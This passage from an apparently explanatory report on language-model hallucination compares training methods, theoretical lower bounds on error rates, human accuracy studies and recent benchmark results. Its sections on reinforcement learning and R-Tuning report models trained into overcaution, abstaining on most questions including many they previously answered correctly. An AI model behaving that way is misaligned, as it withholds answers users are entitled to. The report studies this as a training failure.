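| Search | Documents | Not essential | No | No |
| Agreement and semantic entropy | None | A model that compares meanings | For every question | No |
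| Probes and steering | True and false examples | None after set-up | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed threshold | Answer key for a test set | A confidence score | Only if the score requires it | No |
| RL with a factuality reward | Answer key or references | Throughout training | Throughout training | Yes |

### Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test under equal conditions, comparing supervised, preference and RL methods on the same models and questions. The table gives its results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries that the model answered from memory. The last column is calculated from the others.

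| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| SFT on true answers | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 40% |
| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 18.4% | 56.8% | 57% |
| DPO with abstention pairs | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% | 41% |
| RL, right or otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| RL, +1/0/−1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

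The models trained with R-Tuning and with RL using the +1/0/−1 reward abstained about equally often, but the RL model gave ten more right answers per 100 questions and seven fewer wrong ones. The DPO model was no more accurate on the questions it attempted than the untrained model, so it had learned to abstain but not which questions to abstain on. R-Tuning also transferred badly to multiple-choice science questions. The model had answered 82% of them correctly before training but abstained on 88% afterwards.

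RL could also make models too cautious. After training with the +1/0/−1 reward, Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83% of NaturalQuestions and got 12% right, hardly better than the 9% it got right after R-Tuning. Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when groups of answers with only errors and abstentions greatly outnumber those with abstentions and right answers, so abstaining nearly always scores above average. KARL rewards an abstention only if none of the sampled answers to that question is right, and penalises it otherwise. It also begins with a stage that mostly rewards right answers, which helped Llama keep more of them.

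These results favour RL, but Gao and colleagues designed the winning method and compared it with simple relabelling, which had also been too cautious in Altinisik and colleagues' tests. Nobody in these studies compared RL with VeriFY. The two methods' separate results on the same trivia dataset can't show which works better, because the untrained Llama model got 80% right in one study and 72% in the other.

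*Features as Rewards* also reports better results for RL. When the probe didn't intervene during the answer, the supervised model reduced hallucinations by 9.6%, less than a third of the RL model's reduction. The SFT runs were additions to the study. One was added at the request of other researchers, and its training was often unstable at one of the two learning rates tried.

SFT can also teach a model to abstain, which gives RL abstentions to reinforce. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on open-ended mathematics problems. The model almost never abstained beforehand, so RL alone had almost none to reinforce, and the trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong. When SFT on some "I don't know" answers came first, the model after RL abstained on 39% of the problems, got 26% wrong and got only 35% right. The tests used about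 100 questions and somewhat different rewards, and did not include a model trained with SFT alone. The results suggest that a little SFT on "I don't know" answers can get a model to abstain, but that too much can reduce its right answers more than its errors.

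## Whether some errors are unavoidable

None of these methods eliminated errors, and some theorists argue that no method could. Their best-known arguments concern facts that rarely appear in the training text, questions that no program can always answer correctly, and mistakes that accumulate as an answer gets longer. These arguments rule out much less than people often assume.

### Facts that appear only once

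Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, analysed models fresh from pretraining. They separate systematic facts, which follow from a rule, from arbitrary facts, which don't. A model that has learned arithmetic can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it, but it can't work out from a rule what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. They proved that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. This holds even if everything in the training data is true.

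The link to single appearances comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three obscure people. If we remove a statement at random, there is a 30% chance that it concerns someone who no longer appears in the collection. The next statement from the same source is in a similar position, so it also has about a 30% chance of concerning someone new. The model may give the three obscure birthdays correctly, since they are used only to estimate how many others are missing from its training data.

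A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability are, on average, equally common in real text. Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. If 20% of the birthday statements in real text concern people missing from the training data, about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements will also give birthdays that aren't in that data. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so about 19.9% of the model's birthday statements will be false (0.2 × 364/365).

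With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − *C* − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *M* is the share of training facts that appear once, *C* is the model's miscalibration, *F* and *H* are the numbers of true and false statements that could be made, and *n* is the number of training documents. For a stranger's lunch, false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones and the third term almost vanishes. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, so the formula guarantees nothing, even though the reasoning behind it still predicts about 20%.

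The September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, whose other half blames benchmarks for rewarding guesses, repairs this. It also adds questions and "I don't know" replies to the analysis. For birthdays, the new bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples that contain the only answer to their question, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. If *s* is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The calculation assumes that users ask about people as often as the training text discusses them. If they ask mostly about celebrities, fewer of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen.

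Training on more text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many large collections the share of items appearing only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. But their result gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, because real references usually appear in several places. They suggest that limited model capacity may explain those errors.

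### Judging a statement and generating one

The 2025 paper derives a more general bound by comparing two tasks: generating true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Take a test in which half the statements come from real, error-free text and half are false ones chosen at random. Count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible false statements. The model can then make two kinds of mistake:

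- It accepts false statements. Each has a probability above 1/*E*, so a model that accepts a tenth of them must generate false statements at least a tenth of the time.
- It rejects true statements. A calibrated model gives rejected statements as much probability in total as they have in real text. Few statements are true, and each rejected one gets a tiny probability, so most of this total has to fall on false ones.

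The rate of generated errors must therefore be at least about as large as these two rates added together. Since the test is half true and half false, the overall rate of misjudgement is their average, which gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements. A calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test will generate errors about 20% of the time or more, provided *V*/*E* is small.

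The model gives each date a probability of 1/365 when it has never seen a person's birthday, which is just below the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore rejects all 365 dates, including the true one. Since the true date makes up half of the balanced test, its misjudgement rate is 50%, and the lower bound on its error rate is close to 100%.

Because the bound covers any statement a model misjudges, it also applies to errors that a better model would avoid. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model reads the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. The misjudgement rate therefore depends on the model, and better training or reasoning can lower it.

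### Giving up calibration

Both bounds subtract the model's miscalibration, so a model can escape them by being miscalibrated. Suppose the model with 20% unfamiliar birthdays replies "I don't know" to all of them. Real text usually states the date, so the model is now miscalibrated by about 20 percentage points and the bound falls to zero. The model can still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, which is that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. OpenAI's researchers conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says it doesn't know.

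Giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent errors if the model keeps making new claims. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed this using the share of a model's output that doesn't appear in its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If at most one unseen statement in 10,000 is true and the model can't tell which, there is at least a 99% chance that 99% or more of its new output is false. If the model spreads its guesses widely, most will be false, and if it concentrates on a few statements, it will probably pick false ones. This bound doesn't weaken as the training data grow.

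The result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it doesn't apply to new statements that a model can work out, such as sums. Das and Srivastava also used 2,350 customer reviews to train simple models that choose each word based on the few words before it. Judges rejected more of the output from models that produced more new text. However, the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true, so the experiment is weak evidence about modern chatbots.

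Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucinations even while the model continues to produce new statements. This supports Goldberg's case for telling a model when it is wrong. OpenAI's researchers cite a similar 2018 result by Hanneke and colleagues. If a judge can check whether a learner's outputs are valid, the learner needs only a reasonable amount of data to minimise hallucinations, although the method requires too much computation to be practical. Neither result requires the feedback to be a reward.

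Search is another way to avoid errors, because a system needs only one accessible copy of a fact to look it up. Kalai and Vempala suggest that consulting a database may help even if it contains only the training data, since a model may not have stored everything it read. Search can't supply a fact that nobody has published, and a model that finds nothing still has to abstain to avoid an error. Search also may not correct a miscount.

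These bounds also leave out errors about facts the model knows. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked models from four companies to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description that ruled one of them out. A physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, but a model may choose him because his name often appears beside the theory. When the question supplied only the candidates' names, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. Models still made many errors even when they correctly answered questions about the relevant facts. The researchers designed the questions as traps, so these rates don't reflect everyday use, but the wide range suggests that many of the errors are avoidable.

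### Questions that defeat every program

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a broader claim that doesn't depend on calibration. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that always finishes and returns an answer. In their setup, every question has one correct answer, and a model counts as hallucinating if it gets even one question wrong. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. The table shows a small version with three models and three questions that have numerical answers.

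| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **7** | 3 | 5 |
| Model B | 2 | **4** | 5 |
| Model C | 7 | 4 | **1** |
| Correct answer | 8 | 5 | 2 |

We create the correct answers by adding 1 to each number on the diagonal, so Model A is wrong on the first question, Model B on the second and Model C on the third. The same procedure works for an endless list of models and questions, and the list can include every stage of each model's training. More data or a different design doesn't help, because the altered model is already on the list. A variation makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

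Xu and colleagues define the correct answers in their proof so that they contradict the models, so the proof doesn't show that models must get birthdays, drug doses or historical dates wrong. They also list some real problems that are too hard for certain models. One is to write out every string of a given length using two letters, and there are more than a quintillion such strings of 60 letters. No program can decide every question of logical entailment in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, however long it runs.

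A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer, and Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Checking its own work does not guarantee that a model will avoid them, because the model and its check together form another program to which the theorem applies. An outside source that already contains the right answers can help, since the theorem assumes that the model learns only from examples.

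The theorem also doesn't establish how often errors occur. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

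Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as developers like, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long users' questions tend to be. Their proof doesn't assume any pattern that would let a model infer one answer from another, so the data would have to cover almost every question users are likely to ask. This is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's result, which uses facts that appear only once in the training data to gauge how far the data fall short of such coverage.

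### Mistakes that compound with length

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that models that write one token at a time cannot be made reliably factual. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens remains correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 5,000-token answer has less than a 1% chance.

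Like the earlier formula for claims in a long answer, this one assumes that errors are independent and equally likely throughout. In practice, many tokens only complete a word or a familiar phrase, and most of the risk comes from a few, such as the year in a sentence about a bridge. If 5 tokens in a 200-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest are safe, the answer is correct 95% of the time. If all 200 tokens had that 1% chance, it would be correct 13% of the time.

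LeCun's argument also assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose that at each step a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong or, if it is already wrong, a 1% chance of noticing and correcting the mistake. The probability that it is wrong at a given step then levels off at about 9% (0.001/0.011). However, a model may build on an early mistake instead of correcting it, as Schulman observed.

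Writing one token at a time doesn't in itself make a model less truthful. Kalai and Vempala show that any set of probabilities for whole documents can also be expressed as probabilities for each next token, so training on next tokens is statistically the same as training on documents. They acknowledge that limits on computation may still cause problems, for example when a model begins a sentence that it can't complete truthfully.

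The argument is more convincing when applied to the separate claims in a long answer, where each uncorrected falsehood stays in the text. Leaving out doubtful claims reduces the chances for error, and checking a draft makes each remaining claim less likely to be wrong. In the 1,000-token example, a check that corrected 90% of the errors would raise the chance of a correct answer from 37% to about 90%, though the errors it missed would still accumulate with length.

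### Whether people face the same limits

A person who has read the same text as a model has no more information about a stranger's birthday, but people don't normally try to reproduce the frequencies of statements in what they've read. Kalai and Vempala suggest that people avoid inventing book titles because they know that a made-up inequality can be true, while a made-up title won't belong to a real book. Their limit therefore distinguishes people from pretrained text predictors, but not from models that have learned to abstain.

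The computability argument doesn't obviously favor people, who can't write out a quintillion strings either. Writing one word at a time doesn't distinguish models from people, since human speakers also produce one word at a time, as OpenAI's researchers point out. A careful writer can revise a draft before anyone reads it, and developers can let a model do the same.

If any of these arguments sets a minimum error rate for a model that can abstain and consult sources, a person with the same information would face that minimum too. Both the model and the person still have to recognise when they lack an answer, and Park and colleagues found that commercial models often failed to do this.

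## How often careful people get facts wrong

People and models may make errors at very different rates even if they face the same theoretical limits. Comparing them requires measured error rates for people, which depend heavily on what a person can do before answering. A "careful human" could be a person answering from memory, an expert with sources and time, or an institution such as an encyclopaedia, whose editors review work before publishing it. A closed-book model is best compared with the person answering from memory, and a model with search is best compared with the expert.

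### Answering from memory

People answering from memory have no general error rate, because the rate depends so heavily on the questions. The same person might be right about nearly every street in their own town and wrong about nearly every medieval Korean king. Psychologists have instead studied whether people know which of their answers to trust.

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had people choose between two answers to questions such as which of two causes of death was more common, then state the odds that they were right. When participants gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right about 73% of the time. Those odds imply 99% accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, and the true value fell outside more than 40% of them. People who answer only when they feel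 almost certain can therefore still give many wrong answers.

This overconfidence varies with question difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that it was greatest when people did little better than chance, and that people tended to be underconfident on easy questions. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) objected that researchers had favoured tricky questions, and found that overconfidence mostly disappeared when they drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which was larger. Results from SimpleQA call for similar caution because its questions are deliberately difficult.

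Some professions are much better calibrated. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when American weather forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained on about 30% of those occasions. Forecasters state a probability every day and learn the outcome within hours. Expert bridge players, who also get quick results, are better than amateurs at predicting whether they will make a contract. Doctors often wait much longer to learn whether a diagnosis was right, if they learn at all. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, doctors greatly overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia. That may partly reflect caution, since missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

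Quick feedback thus seems to help people as well as models. Damani and colleagues' reward for honest confidence uses a squared penalty that comes from a score the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. But forecasters work from measurements and computer models, and being well calibrated about rain doesn't make someone a good judge of how well they know history.

### Looking up a single fact

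Wei and colleagues, who built SimpleQA, also measured how well people answer its questions when they can consult sources. Two people, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, had independently answered every question in the finished test. The researchers then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third trainer and compared the replies with the answer key.

| Result | Answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Matched the key | 944 |
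| Right, but the automatic grader marked it wrong | 15 |
| Incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a full date | 7 |
| Contradicted the source that the trainer had cited | 6 |
| The question or its answer key was faulty | 28 |

The trainer's error rate is 5.6% according to the automatic grader, 4.1% after correcting the grader's mistakes, and 1.3% when counting only the 13 answers for which the trainer was to blame. With 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.3% rate is about 0.8% to 2.2%.

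Wei and colleagues estimated from the 28 faulty items that about 3% of the test has errors. Often the problem was that sources conflicted or a question had more than one correct answer. Two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at the same exhibition in two different years. Grading strictly by the answer key would mark a careful person wrong on some of these questions.

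These figures probably overstate people's accuracy, because the researchers had already removed every question on which the first two trainers disagreed. In *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of the same type, independent annotators agreed on only 77.5% of the 1,501 original items, and experts then rejected 19.4% of those that remained. These percentages show how much unsuitable material such filtering can remove, but they are not error rates, because annotators can disagree when a question is vague and experts can reject an item for reasons other than a false answer.

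### Representing a source correctly

Researchers who write medical articles have expertise, documents and usually plenty of time. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, reviewed studies that checked whether the sources cited in such articles support the articles' claims. Misspelled names and wrong page numbers didn't count as errors. An error was major if the source did not support the claim at all, and minor if the article distorted a detail. For example, one article made a minor error by mentioning "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

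Baethge and Jergas combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of citations had an error and 11.9% had a major one. Results for individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%. Their 2025 update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 citations. It estimates an overall error rate of 16.9% (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and a major error rate of 8.0%.

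Most of this apparent improvement comes from the method of counting. An article may cite the same work several times, and many of the older studies counted the errors in all these passages but divided by the number of works in the reference list. If an article cites 10 works in 16 places and misrepresents them in 3, its error rate is 30% per work but about 19% per passage. The update divides by the number of passages, which it estimates where a study didn't report it. When Baethge and Jergas applied this method to the original 28 studies, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no improvement in citation accuracy since the 1980s.

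The method may now underestimate error rates instead of overestimating them. The average error rate was 12.7% in studies where the number of passages had to be estimated, and 21.5% in the rest.

Many of the studies also count secondary citations as errors, where an author cites a review article instead of the research it describes. These made up an estimated 5.3% of citations, and the claims they accompany may be true. Even a major error doesn't prove a claim false, because another work might support it. These rates are therefore more like a model's rate of unsupported statements when it answers from documents than its rate of false answers from memory.

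Peer review evidently misses many of these errors. Baethge and Jergas recommend that editors and reviewers make spot checks. They also warn readers not to rely on a journal's prestige, which was only weakly related to accuracy.

### Encyclopaedias under expert review

The best-known test of a reviewed reference work is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, published in Nature in December 2005. The journal's news staff chose scientific topics and sent experts the entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica without saying which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the staff counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. The experts found only eight serious errors, four in each encyclopaedia.

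In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica called for a retraction and complained that some reviewers had seen only parts of its articles. One reviewer faulted the entry on lipids for omissions after reading a 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. Other texts sent to reviewers came from Britannica's yearbooks or its encyclopaedia for students, and the text on the aldol reaction combined pieces of two articles.

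Encyclopædia Britannica also objected that nobody had checked the reviewers' claims. One reviewer had "corrected" the name of the Italian town Crotone to Crotona. Another wanted the entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev to call him the 13th surviving child in his family, but the company replied that scholars disagree on whether he was 13th or 14th. Many of the alleged omissions were matters of editorial judgement, such as leaving a chemical equation out of an article for general readers.

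Nature (2006) refused to retract. It admitted that it hadn't checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that any mistakes would have affected both encyclopaedias equally, because the reviewers didn't know which they were reading. It had also used excerpts from both. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but both error totals could still be too high if reviewers wrongly reported as many errors in Wikipedia as in Britannica.

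Nature noted that Britannica had contested fewer than half of the points. Even if the company was right about all of these, at least 62 of the 123 would stand, which gives a rough minimum of about 1.5 errors per entry. The reviewers may also have missed some errors.

### Newspapers under deadline

Newspapers also have editors, but much less time. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier sent 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to their sources and asked what was wrong. He received 3,287 replies. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that 48% of the American stories had at least one factual error. The sources reported misquotations in 21% of stories, inaccurate headlines in 15% and wrong numbers in 13%.

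The share of stories with errors rises to 61% when subjective errors are included, such as giving too much weight to one aspect of an event. The journalist Jonathan Stray lists Maier's survey alongside earlier American ones, dating back to 1936, which found errors in 41% to 60% of stories.

Maier found an average of 1.36 errors per story. If the errors fell at random, about 74% of stories would have at least one, but only 61% did, so the errors cluster, as hallucinations seem to do in chatbots' answers.

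Sources aren't neutral judges of accuracy. They may regret what they said and call it a misquotation, and those who reply to surveys may be the ones with complaints. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast found that reporters disputed most of the errors that sources alleged. However, independent checking hasn't shown newspapers to be much more accurate. Porlezza and colleagues describe an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items and found only 25 without an error. In the study's survey of 134 sources, just 3.4% rated the errors they had found as serious or very serious.

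Their own surveys found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, though only 15% of the Italian sources replied. According to the magazine Slate, a follow-up study by Maier found 1,220 stories with factual errors, and newspapers had corrected only 23 of them.

### What review before publication can achieve

Short answers that several people check are much more accurate than news stories. In *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), 44 annotators wrote questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables. A second annotator checked every answer, and further reviewers checked the corrections. In the first check, annotators approved 39% of the drafts unchanged, sent 51% back for minor corrections and discarded 10%. About a tenth of the problems they found were factual. If each faulty draft had only one problem, roughly 6% of the drafts contained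 a factual error.

An audit of 481 finished questions found errors in eight (1.7%, 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). Most of the errors involved ambiguous wording. The auditors compared the answers with the original Wikipedia tables, so they wouldn't have noticed a mistake in Wikipedia.

The error rate again depends heavily on whether errors are counted per question or per item. If the average list had five items and each of the eight flawed answers contained one wrong item, the rate would be 1.7% per question and 0.3% per item.

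### A range for each kind of careful human

| Kind of careful human | Measured error rate | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Person answering from memory | No general range | Depends on the questions and on how readily the person abstains |
| Person with sources and time, single facts | About 1% to 4% of questions | SimpleQA's trainers weren't subject experts, and earlier checks had removed disputed questions |
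| Expert with sources and time, citations | About 8% with a major error, 17% with any error | An unsupported claim may still be true |
| Institution, short reference answers | About 2% to 3% of questions | Includes ambiguous questions |
| Institution, encyclopaedia entries on science | About 1.5 to 4 faults per entry, 0.1 of them serious | Includes omissions; the lower figure accepts all of Britannica's objections |
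| Institution, newspaper stories | About half with a factual error | Mostly relies on the judgement of sources |

The rates for encyclopaedias and newspapers look far worse than those for short questions, largely because an article contains many claims. None of these studies counted the claims. If a typical Britannica entry made 50 to 100 claims, 1.5 to 2.9 faults per entry would be 1.5% to 6% of claims. This overstates the share of false claims, since some faults were omissions. The four serious errors alone would be 0.1% to 0.2% of claims. That is still two to four times the one in 2,000 needed to keep 99% of 20-claim answers free of error.

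## How current models compare with careful people

People with sources and time get about 1% to 4% of single-fact questions wrong. The gap between models and that standard is harder to judge, because few tests give people and models the same task and press reports often misread published "hallucination rates". Models have improved quickly over the past year, but the remaining gap depends on whether they can search and how often they are allowed to decline to answer.

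### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience v1.1, launched in October 2026, is the broadest current test of recall. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them without search or other tools. Another language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, and ranges from −100 to +100.

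In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had scored above zero on the original test, and that the highest score was Gemini 3 Pro's 13. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the new one drops questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the change of questions can't explain the rise.

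Voss (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2% of factual questions. Artificial Analysis gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning the wrong-when-not-right rate, and gives a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, a rate of 4%. Voss therefore probably attributed Argon's figure to Carbon.

Carbon's error rate over all questions follows from its net score and its hallucination rate, assuming that partly correct answers don't affect the net score. If *A* is the percentage it gets right, then

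*A* − 0.11 × (100 − *A*) = 54,

which makes *A* about 59% and the error rate about 4.6%. By coincidence, this is close to the figure that Voss reported. The same reasoning works for Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis publishes an accuracy of 68%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong-when-not-right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.9% | 11% | 54 |
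| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also gives almost five times as many wrong answers. Argon must answer fewer correctly than either, because its net score is no higher than Fable's 46, so it gets at most about 48% of the questions right. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but that describes its net score, not its hallucination rate.

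The same confusion affects older figures. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported in March 2026 that xAI's Grok 4.20 had set a record by avoiding a wrong answer in 78% of the cases where it didn't have the right one. Voss presented the other 22% as the hallucination rate over all questions.

The wrong-when-not-right rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable correctly answered half of the questions it now leaves unanswered or partly answered, its rate would go from 69% to 81% (22 out of 27), even though its error rate over all questions would stay at 22%.

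Artificial Analysis lists no human score for this test. The third trainer in OpenAI's SimpleQA experiment had an error rate of 4.1% after correction for grading mistakes, which is close to Carbon's. But that trainer answered different questions and could consult sources, and got about 95% right, while Carbon worked from memory and got 59% right. Someone answering 3,000 specialist questions from memory would surely know far fewer answers than Carbon does. Whether they would give fewer wrong answers depends on how readily they admitted they didn't know, and people who feel almost certain are often wrong.

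AA-Omniscience bars search, which most chatbot users have, so its score isn't an estimate of how often a chatbot with search misleads its users. Stored knowledge still matters when search is available, because a model has to know something about a subject to search for it well and to notice when a result looks wrong. In their paper on the original test, Jackson and colleagues describe a chat application that gave poorer results when the model had little stored knowledge.

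Another objection is that the four grades don't account for doubt, so a hedged wrong answer gets the same penalty as a confident one, as on SimpleQA. Careful people often hedge, and the test misses much of what a model's answers can convey about its confidence.

There is less reason to suspect that models have memorised the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of them, and across 86 models the average difference in net score between the public and private questions was only 0.2 points. The test also gives developers a reason to care about abstention, because it makes up 15% of the firm's widely quoted Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This partly addresses Kalai and colleagues' complaint that the main leaderboards reward only right answers.

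### Looking up a fact

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, can be compared more closely with the SimpleQA trainer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi entered 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google's search engine twice and checked the replies with a language model. The Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 produced them, and 91% in February 2026, after the switch to Gemini 3.

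The trainer matched the answer key on 94.4% of a sample of the same questions. The gap looks small partly because the test has flaws. Faulty questions and grading mistakes accounted for 4.3 points of the trainer's 5.6% error rate. If they added as much to the Overviews' error rate, about 5% of the Overviews' answers were actually wrong or missing, compared with 1.3% of the trainer's. This is a rough estimate, since Oumi used a different grader, which made its own mistakes.

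The system's errors resemble those of a hurried reader. Asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism page but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River. It also found a page listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, then claimed there was no record of his induction.

With Gemini 2, the pages Google linked to did not fully support 37% of the correct answers. With Gemini 3, accuracy improved, but that share rose to 56%. A careful person who looks up a fact can normally point to where they found it, but a user who followed Google's links would often be unable to fully confirm a true answer, and so would have trouble telling it from a false one.

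Google replied that the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Both points are fair, but the trainer faced the same questions, so Google's objections do little to explain the gap between the trainer and the Overviews.

### Citing sources in a longer conversation

*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to professional research. It tests models in multi-turn conversations about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and asks for a citation with each factual claim. An automatic judge looks up the cited material and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. The table gives the hallucination rates of two leading models from late 2025.

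| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

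Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where a model working from memory has to reproduce exact titles and recommendations. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases with search than without it, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding.

The nearest human figure is Baethge and Jergas's estimate that 16.9% of citations in medical articles misrepresent their source in some way and 8.0% do so seriously. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 29.2% on medical guidelines even with search. The comparison is loose, because medical authors choose what to write about and usually know the literature, while the benchmark's questions are deliberately hard. It still suggests that in late 2025 the best models with search were less reliable with sources than published researchers, whose own record is poor. Both companies have since released several newer models.

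Google DeepMind (2025) also found larger gains with search than from memory. Its FACTS tests cover recall, search, answering from a document and answering questions about images. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the error rate fell by 55% on the search questions and by 35% on the recall questions. The highest overall score, from Gemini 3 Pro, was only 68.8%.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

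A careful person who gets a simple question right rarely gets it wrong later. To test models for this consistency, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 prompts that they considered easy for people and surprising for a leading model to fail. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. In one example, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them.

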